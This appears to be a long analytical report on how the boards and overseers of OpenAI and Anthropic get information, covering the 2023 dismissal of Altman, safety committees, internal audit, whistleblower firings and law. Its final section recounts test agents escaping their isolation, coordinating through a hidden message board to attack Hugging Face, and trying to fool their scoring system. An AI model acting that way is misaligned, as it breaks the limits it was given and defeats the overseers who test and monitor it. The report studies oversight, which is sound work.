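Murati's main complaint was that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever made a similar complaint, testifying that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

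One dispute was over Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023 she published a paper, written with others, that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to TechCrunch's report of McCauley's testimony, Altman lied to another director by saying that McCauley wanted Toner removed. Toner says more generally that Altman lied to other directors to push her out (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

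Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He testified that he and Altman had discussed whether Toner should leave, and that he had supported the idea at least at one point.

Directors who hear different accounts may each find their own version plausible. They discover the contradiction only when they compare accounts, which is difficult at a meeting the chief executive attends. Until then, they may distrust one another rather than their source. A director's belief that a colleague wants to remove Toner, for example, could affect a vote before anyone checks it. Regular meetings without executives would give the independent directors a chance to compare accounts before a crisis.

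Altman disputes this description of his conduct. Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person".

### Evidence that the board could not easily share

Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three independent directors, who asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote them a 52-page memo and opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

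The directors therefore had documents, but much of the evidence came from one person. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked her information with several of the people involved, including Kwon, and told the lawyers that it had not occurred to him to do so. His memo suggested that the directors speak to certain employees, but he did not recall discussing this with them. Looking back, he said that second-hand knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

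This became a serious problem when the board had to explain the dismissal to employees. Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She had supplied much of the material in the memo, but she wanted Altman to return because she feared that OpenAI would collapse without him. Publishing the screenshots could have exposed her as their source and would have raised questions about claims that Sutskever had not checked.

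Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing Altman's dismissal as "an evil coup". Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with an offer to buy some of their shares. They threatened to leave in large numbers. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Microsoft worked to restore the previous arrangement. The directors were asking people to accept a conclusion about Altman's honesty without showing them its basis.

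Three weeks later, Toner still declined to discuss the specific events behind the decision. She told The Wall Street Journal that it was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. The decision was hard to explain partly because the case rested on a pattern. Toner said later that Altman could always give an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for a single event. To show how the events fitted together, the directors needed several examples they could discuss openly.

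A dated record of important assurances would have helped. For each one, the directors could have noted what Altman told them, what they later found out and which document it came from. They could then have asked him to respond before they voted, and given the staff a short summary without revealing who had complained. Even some of Altman's critics faulted how the directors acted. Murati said the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted", and Sutskever thought its inexperience had led it to rush. Altman called the episode a "failure in governance" and attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

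### The WilmerHale review

Altman made the old board's departure a condition of his return. Toner and McCauley resigned, and of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. A committee that included two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

OpenAI cited the review's conclusions when Toner made her accusations public in 2024. According to the company's statement in Fortune (2024), the review concluded that the board had not dismissed Altman because of worries about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. In its published summary, OpenAI also said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

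Much of this is compatible with Toner's explanation. She too said the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because a technical advance had alarmed them. The conclusion about their motives is evidence against describing the dismissal as a response to a dangerous model, but it does not establish whether Altman misinformed them about the three changes to GPT-4 or failed to disclose his ownership of the fund. The missed reviews mattered to the directors largely as evidence of whether they could rely on Altman's reports.

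People disagree about how much weight the review deserves. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that the investigators had not told the public what really happened. Musk's lawyer showed the jury messages that Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, exchanged the weekend after the dismissal about who should join the new board. Altman replied that he had needed reassurance before returning, and that the old directors had appointed the new ones. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers but was too far removed to judge the investigation.

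## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors are entitled to know now

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise it because a charity controls it, agreed not to object in return for commitments. Some of these concern what directors learn about safety. Anthropic's arrangements come from its own corporate documents, which allow a trust to choose most of the board.

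OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public mission as well as returns for shareholders. The nonprofit that controls it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped that plan after attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California intervened.

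### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, sets out the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board. The committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment" across OpenAI. It can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

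The foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send this contract to California's attorney general but has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, points out that outsiders therefore don't know which decisions OpenAI counts as safety and security decisions. The committee clearly has power over releases, but it is less clear whether it must approve a training run or a new use of a model inside the company.

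Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, described its work under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. At other times, he said, it asked for more data before its final review, and the release waited until the data arrived. A request for data can therefore delay a release as effectively as an objection, if the committee makes it beforehand. This is Kolter's account of his own committee, and the public does not know when or why it used these powers.

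On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must disregard the financial interests of shareholders, so a director who asks for another month of tests does not have to show that the delay is good for the business.

### What the committee's chair can see

Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Delaware law lets a director inspect a corporation's records for purposes related to the job, but an observer like Kolter has only the rights he is given by agreement. Under the memorandum, he may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive all the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security.

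Kolter should therefore know at least as much as the company's directors, but he might not know any more than they do. If managers told those directors nothing about a launch, as former directors say happened with ChatGPT, Kolter could receive nothing either without management breaking this promise. The memorandum does not list reports that management must send the committee, set deadlines for them, or require management to tell the committee about an incident. The approval right fills part of this gap, because managers have to explain what they want to release. But they may have no similar occasion to mention a near miss or a gradual change in how engineers use an internal model.

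The foundation has a broader right, which the committee could use to interview engineers or ask for its own analysts. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, models and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The memorandum does not name incident logs or raw test results, but it would be hard to argue that a safety committee has no reasonable need for them.

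It's unclear whether the foundation has used this right for oversight. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to supervise the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". The committee consists of part-time directors. Without staff, they could not themselves read, for example, the more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in the weeks around their attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The directors would have to rely on a summary by the managers whose decisions they were examining.

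### Two boards with mostly the same members

When OpenAI reorganised, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also joined the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the reason as "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two more directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run banks that are OpenAI customers.

The overlap lets foundation directors who sit on the company's board hear about the business directly, while an entirely separate foundation board would depend on what the company told it. But most of the people who supervise the company for the foundation are reviewing decisions they took part in. If management misleads them as company directors, they bring the same mistaken belief to the foundation's meetings.

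The attorneys general therefore required that within a year a second director join Kolter in serving only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Whether Christiano's appointment meets the requirement depends on which attorney general's wording applies. Delaware asked for at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board, and Kolter and Christiano fit that description. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it, so if "current" means current in October 2025, one of the longer-serving directors would have to leave the company's board. OpenAI's statement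 that a second director would "transition" to the foundation's board alone fits this stricter reading better. The deadline for meeting the requirement fell in late October 2026.

Christiano can judge technical evidence that most directors would need explained. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", so he evidently does not expect his presence on the committee to reassure anyone by itself.

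Christiano's rights to information are less certain than Kolter's, because the memorandum gives only the chair the right to attend meetings and receive papers. The foundation's announcement gives Christiano an observer's seat but doesn't specify which papers he will receive. He also remains an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of models. This recusal avoids a conflict of interest, but it prevents him from using his government work to check what he hears at OpenAI.

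### What the attorneys general hear

The attorneys general have their strongest information rights over changes to OpenAI's structure. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its own special voting rights. It must give the same notice before either organization moves its headquarters out of the state. Each notice must contain all the material facts. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot shorten the review by sending the details later. The attorney general can also request further information and hire experts at the foundation's expense.

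OpenAI must also give California advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, and copies of the approval contract and its material amendments. The state's attorney general would learn if OpenAI formally weakened the committee, but might not learn if managers kept it uninformed, since that would require no amendment.

No clause requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general of a training run, a dangerous test result or a security incident, but he could raise these at regular meetings. Senior people from the company must be available to him every quarter, and more often if needed, and members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI has agreed to provide timely information about its operations for these meetings. The memorandum does not provide for meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, so unless he asks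 for one, he will hear about safety mainly from the managers that committee oversees. Not For Private Gain notes that nothing about the frequency or content of the meetings is public.

OpenAI's commitments to Delaware include advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. Delaware Attorney General Jennings has an unusually broad interest to protect, because she represents the beneficiaries of charities and OpenAI's charity exists for all of humanity. Her office hired its own lawyers and financial adviser for the review. The California Attorney General stated that he relied solely on information and promises from OpenAI, and he agreed not to object only on condition that the company had left out no material fact. That condition gives OpenAI a reason to be truthful, but he still has to discover an omission before he can act on it. California can take disputes over the memorandum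 to court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent.

OpenAI must also report publicly on its progress toward its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report, due around the end of October 2026, to explain how the safety committee learned of recent incidents and what it did about them.

### Anthropic's trust

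Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this insufficient because the legal form makes directors accountable only to shareholders. They therefore added the trust, which has five trustees. The trust is based on a special class of shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

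In October 2026, Anthropic made public its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The filing describes the current arrangement, in which the trust's share carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot themselves dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

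To use that power well, trustees need to know when a director has failed to question management or has ignored a danger. They reportedly receive regular safety briefings from Anthropic. They can also reportedly request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the reviewer. These reports assess the dangers of Anthropic's models, and the company prepares them under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. The right to approve the reviewer is valuable because the company could otherwise choose a lenient one. But trustees who have seen only management's briefings may not realise that a report needs an outside review.

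Trustees may also learn a good deal at board meetings. Cory Weinberg of The Information cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said that trustees often attend these meetings and advise on policy and safety. If they attend only by custom, management could stop inviting them when a discussion became uncomfortable.

The founders limit what the trust can do. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also regards the trust as a good governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety. The founders might therefore be able to overrule trustees who insisted on seeing unwelcome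 evidence.

Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan knows how a heavily regulated industry tests dangerous products, but he also has a very large company to run. Because the trust controls the board, stock-exchange rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She therefore helps propose some of the directors who will question her and her brother.

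### How the two arrangements compare

OpenAI's safety committee has a clearer right to act before a release than Anthropic's trust does, because it can withhold approval until it receives the evidence it wants. Anthropic's trustees have to change the board first, and by then the company may have released the model. Anthropic's directors can stop a release themselves if they know of a reason to.

Overseers at both companies receive some information without asking. Kolter receives the papers that go to OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's trustees reportedly receive briefings. Managers write both, so overseers would normally see summaries, and they have to ask for anything more. OpenAI's foundation can demand access to models and employees, which would let it check a summary against the underlying work if it had the staff. Anthropic's trustees can reportedly bring in a reviewer with the necessary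 expertise, but the reviewer may look only at the report in question. Anthropic has also agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company continuously.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to withdraw because it needs California's consent to end the memorandum, whereas a company can amend a safety policy it wrote for itself. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because the memorandum protects the committee's powers much more thoroughly than its supply of information.

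### Internal audit as a board's own check

Directors could set up an internal audit function to obtain information that management had not selected. Internal auditors examine how a company manages its risks and whether its controls work, and they report directly to the board. Most listed companies and banks have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that checks on AI developers are this broad. Developers hire outsiders to test particular models or certify their security, but apparently not to establish whether the whole organisation follows its own safety framework.

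A chief audit executive first identifies the company's greatest risks and proposes a plan for which teams, systems and decisions to examine over the coming months. After the board approves the plan, the auditors collect evidence and report what they find. Directors can therefore choose a subject that management would not have put on the agenda. Gomez and colleagues set out four choices that a developer has to make.

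| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models; the systems around them, such as access controls and monitoring; governance, such as release approvals | Checks on models are the most direct but become outdated fastest |
| Staffing | Employees; a chief audit executive with outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees reduce the risk of leaks but may be less independent |
| Access | Policies and organisation charts; internal reports and system documents; interviews, incident records and test results; logs, code and infrastructure | Technical access produces better evidence but increases the risk of leaks |
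| Frequency | Yearly; quarterly or twice a year; whenever a need arises; continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take up more of the staff's time |

A governance audit would suit the problems that OpenAI's former directors described, such as the unapproved enhancements to GPT-4. An auditor needs hardly any knowledge of machine learning to check for written approvals. Governance audits are also the cheapest kind, and their findings stay valid longest because committees and approval procedures change less often than models.

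A complete set of approvals does not show that the tests behind them were good. An audit of the model would examine whether the tests reveal what it can do, and whether its safeguards block harmful requests from someone determined to get round them. A well-tested model can still be stolen if the company protects its weights badly, so auditors also need to examine the surrounding systems. Gomez and colleagues find that auditing the approvals, the model and the surrounding systems together gives the most durable assurance, at the highest cost.

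Major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company that audited its tests once a year could release three models between audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies. A board might order a review of the approval procedure every year, a review of the monitoring of internal models every quarter, and a quick review after an incident.

The most obvious objection is that audits of models are expensive, because they need specialists, secure equipment and repeated tests. They can also delay a release. Gomez and colleagues answer that many developers already give outside evaluators access before a release, so much of the equipment and procedure exists. They also suggest starting with a modest audit function and expanding it as models become more capable. That seems reasonable for a company that has no internal audit, provided the board decides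 when to expand it, since management could keep it modest permanently.

Auditors with access to code and logs could leak secrets or become targets for spies. Gomez and colleagues consider giving auditors different levels of access, having them read sensitive material in a controlled environment, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. They favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists, because employees can then handle the material that outsiders should not see. This reduces the risk of leaks, but directors would depend on the company's own employees for the most sensitive questions.

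Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and most of those who do could earn more by building them. Gomez and colleagues point out that ordinary security and IT auditors can examine access controls, logging and incident response. But a board that doubts its company's tests for dangerous capabilities would still have to compete for the few frontier-model experts or borrow them from outside evaluators.

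Internal audit's independence may be the hardest problem at companies whose founders still run them. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett (2024), which raised this concern earlier. A chief audit executive who reports to the board can still hesitate to criticise a chief executive who controls the audit budget. Directors can reduce this pressure by deciding the auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal themselves, and by meeting the auditor without managers present.

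OpenAI has already promised a committee suited to receive such reports. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the company to have an audit and risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. Kolter may attend the committee's meetings, so he could hear an auditor's findings without waiting for management to forward them. As of September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the committee existed.

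## Staff who warned OpenAI's executives and directors

Employees can tell directors about dangers that management's reports leave out. In 2026 journalists described two attempts by OpenAI staff to warn the company's leaders. Two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of model tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Three safety researchers whom the company had dismissed wrote to the directors.

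### Emails about poorly monitored tests

The New York Times reported the emails on 29 September 2026, in an article that also appeared in DT Next and in The Straits Times, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

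The Times saw the emails, which is fairly strong evidence that executives received a warning and answered it. The claim that nothing changed rests on the employees' word. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, named neither the employees nor the recipients and gave no exact dates. Other staff told it that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. His published comments do not address the emails.

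No public evidence shows that the warning reached the board or a regulator. If Altman, who is a director, received the emails, then one board member knew of it. The other directors depended on executives to pass on a complaint about the executives' own decision. A director who had read the emails could have asked who was monitoring the tests and what the agents could connect to, and urged the board to delay further tests until the answers were satisfactory.

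Earlier warnings about security reached the board. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people who said staff had taken concerns to top leaders and directors, in some cases before ChatGPT launched. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could spy on the company. He gave it to some directors after an outsider hacked into OpenAI. Reuters did not report what the directors did with it.

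Three of Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which researchers test models. Employees often modified these tools without checking whether the changes made them less secure. This fits the two employees' complaint, although Reuters' sources were worried about attackers getting in rather than models getting out. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

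California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later made a similar complaint when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests and had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified. News reports of the suit do not mention the emails, so it is unclear whether Bonta had them when he filed it. He at least knew they existed from the Times article, which came out the same week he sent OpenAI a subpoena.

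### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. They wanted to keep staff able to read a model's chain of thought, and worried about new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. By August 2026, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. If so, at least one director knew of the concern before the dismissals. Balesni did not name the director, and nobody has reported what the director did.

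Balesni also showed a version of the proposal to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an independent AI safety organisation. Balesni says that he had removed company secrets and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood when they investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

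On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later the company called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

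People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI at first said only that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company later told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was.

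All three deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

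OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, as employers normally do. It also says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They are common among people who handle secrets, but the messages deleted here might have cleared the researchers or supported the company's case.

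### The letter to OpenAI's directors

The researchers addressed a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and to two advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They published it on 8 October, the day after a research leader at the company responded to it in a memo to staff.

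In their open letter, the fired safety researchers urged OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers keep talking openly with researchers elsewhere, and to keep its recent promise to embed outside safety auditors. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They wrote that their own outside contacts were made "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

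OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly on 9 October. They agreed that the whole industry must commit to keeping models monitorable, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The directors have not replied in public, so the public response to a letter addressed to the board came from the management whose decision it disputed. The Safety and Security Committee could have asked for the investigation file and interviewed the three researchers itself, and it may have done so privately.

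There is no evidence that the researchers sent the letter to a regulator, though any regulator could read it once it was public. By 31 October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Altman has no legal obligation to do what the representatives asked. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, a step that all three researchers considered a retreat from what Altman had promised, according to thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

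### Where an employee can take a warning

A manager can often fix a problem the same day, but may also have caused it. The two employees who emailed executives asked them to slow down tests that the executives wanted to finish quickly.

An internal reporting line lets employees avoid their manager and perhaps stay anonymous, though anonymity is weak in a small team, where few people could have known the details. The line works only if somebody reads the reports and passes them to the right people. When researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, found a flaw that exposed ChatGPT users' private chats, they used a similar channel, OpenAI's official programme for reports from outsiders. Their report stalled until one of them contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly.

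Directors can overrule management, but they usually have to ask management whether a complaint is true. Employees may also fear the consequences of going to the board. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says this was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give information to investigators during the WilmerHale review, which was carried out on the board's behalf.

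A regulator can demand documents but may have no legal power to act on a warning. Journalists can publish quickly and alert several overseers at once, but they cannot order a company to change anything. The Times article appeared more than two months after the breach.

Confidentiality makes all of these choices harder. A general warning is easy to dismiss, so an employee may need to include test logs or details of a model's design, which are often the company's most valuable secrets. An employee who reveals them to the wrong person can lose their job and face a lawsuit. Clear rules about what employees can share would help. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures, so employees knew in advance what to withhold.

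### The legal protections

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Its definition of these employees does not mention contractors. They may report a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

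The law protects employees who report with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a type the law lists, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

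Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

An older California law covers employees in any job or industry, but only if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. A federal trade-secrets law also lets a person disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation. Neither law covers disclosures to a private safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who knows of no law that does and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. One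 good reason not to have such a law is that an employee could use it to give a company's secrets to any group that claimed to work on safety. But some of these organisations understand frontier models better than most regulators do, so a legislature could protect disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators with their own duty of confidentiality.

The European Union's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, has had an anonymous channel for reports about breaches of the AI Act since November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but would probably struggle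 to use European law to challenge a dismissal in California.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors and protect reports about a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, without SB 53's threshold of deaths or damage. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, which was Aschenbrenner's concern. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

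| Who receives the report | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Protected | Protected | Would be protected |
| A public authority | Attorney general or federal authority | National authorities and EU bodies | Federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| The press | Not protected | Protected in limited cases | Would not be protected |

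### How the protections would apply to the two cases

Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished the two employees who sent the emails, so they may not have needed protection from retaliation. SB 53 does not require an executive to act on a warning or forward an email to the board. The duty to inform directors every quarter applies only to reports made through the anonymous channel. If the employees had used that channel early in 2026, the directors should have seen their warning within about three months, possibly before the July breach.

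If OpenAI retaliated, a court would need to know when the employees wrote, what their jobs were and what danger they described. An engineer who only ran the tests might not count as a covered employee. A complaint about missing monitoring might not describe a catastrophic risk unless the employee explained what an unmonitored agent could do. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so it could be easier to show that OpenAI had departed from its own.

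The three researchers wrote their letter after OpenAI dismissed them, so it cannot have caused the dismissals. A court would look at what they had said earlier inside the company, such as Balesni's discussions with the director and the executive, and Korbak's complaint that METR would not get enough access. Korbak and Balesni both helped investigate the breach and probably count as covered employees. Less is publicly known about Wang's duties. A warning that Astra was already hard to monitor would be a stronger basis for a claim than a proposal about how the whole industry should design future models, which might be too general to describe a specific danger.

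The researchers would have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. It would have to tell the court what information they had mishandled, rather than refer only to a "significant breach of trust", as it did in October.

The court would also need OpenAI's instructions to Korbak about METR, its authorisation for Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, and its policy on Signal. OpenAI's Slack messages may survive even if the Signal messages have not. The people who decided on the dismissals would have to testify about which safety complaints they knew of at the time, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for using Signal in the same way.

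## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face: who was told what, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The tests measured how well several models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with Redwood Research. Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scoring system.

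OpenAI first heard of the attack from Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July. Four days later, it discovered that its own agents were responsible.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI staff had seen similar behaviour weeks earlier. OpenAI disclosed in a technical report of 26 August that an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and had also noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

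On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service that supplies software packages. The responders took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents had internet access again within about a day.

The leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board, although responders had identified it eight days before. OpenAI therefore restarted the tests while those leaders lacked facts that other employees had. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have" instead, which is closer to admitting a mistake.

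### From the attack to the August reports

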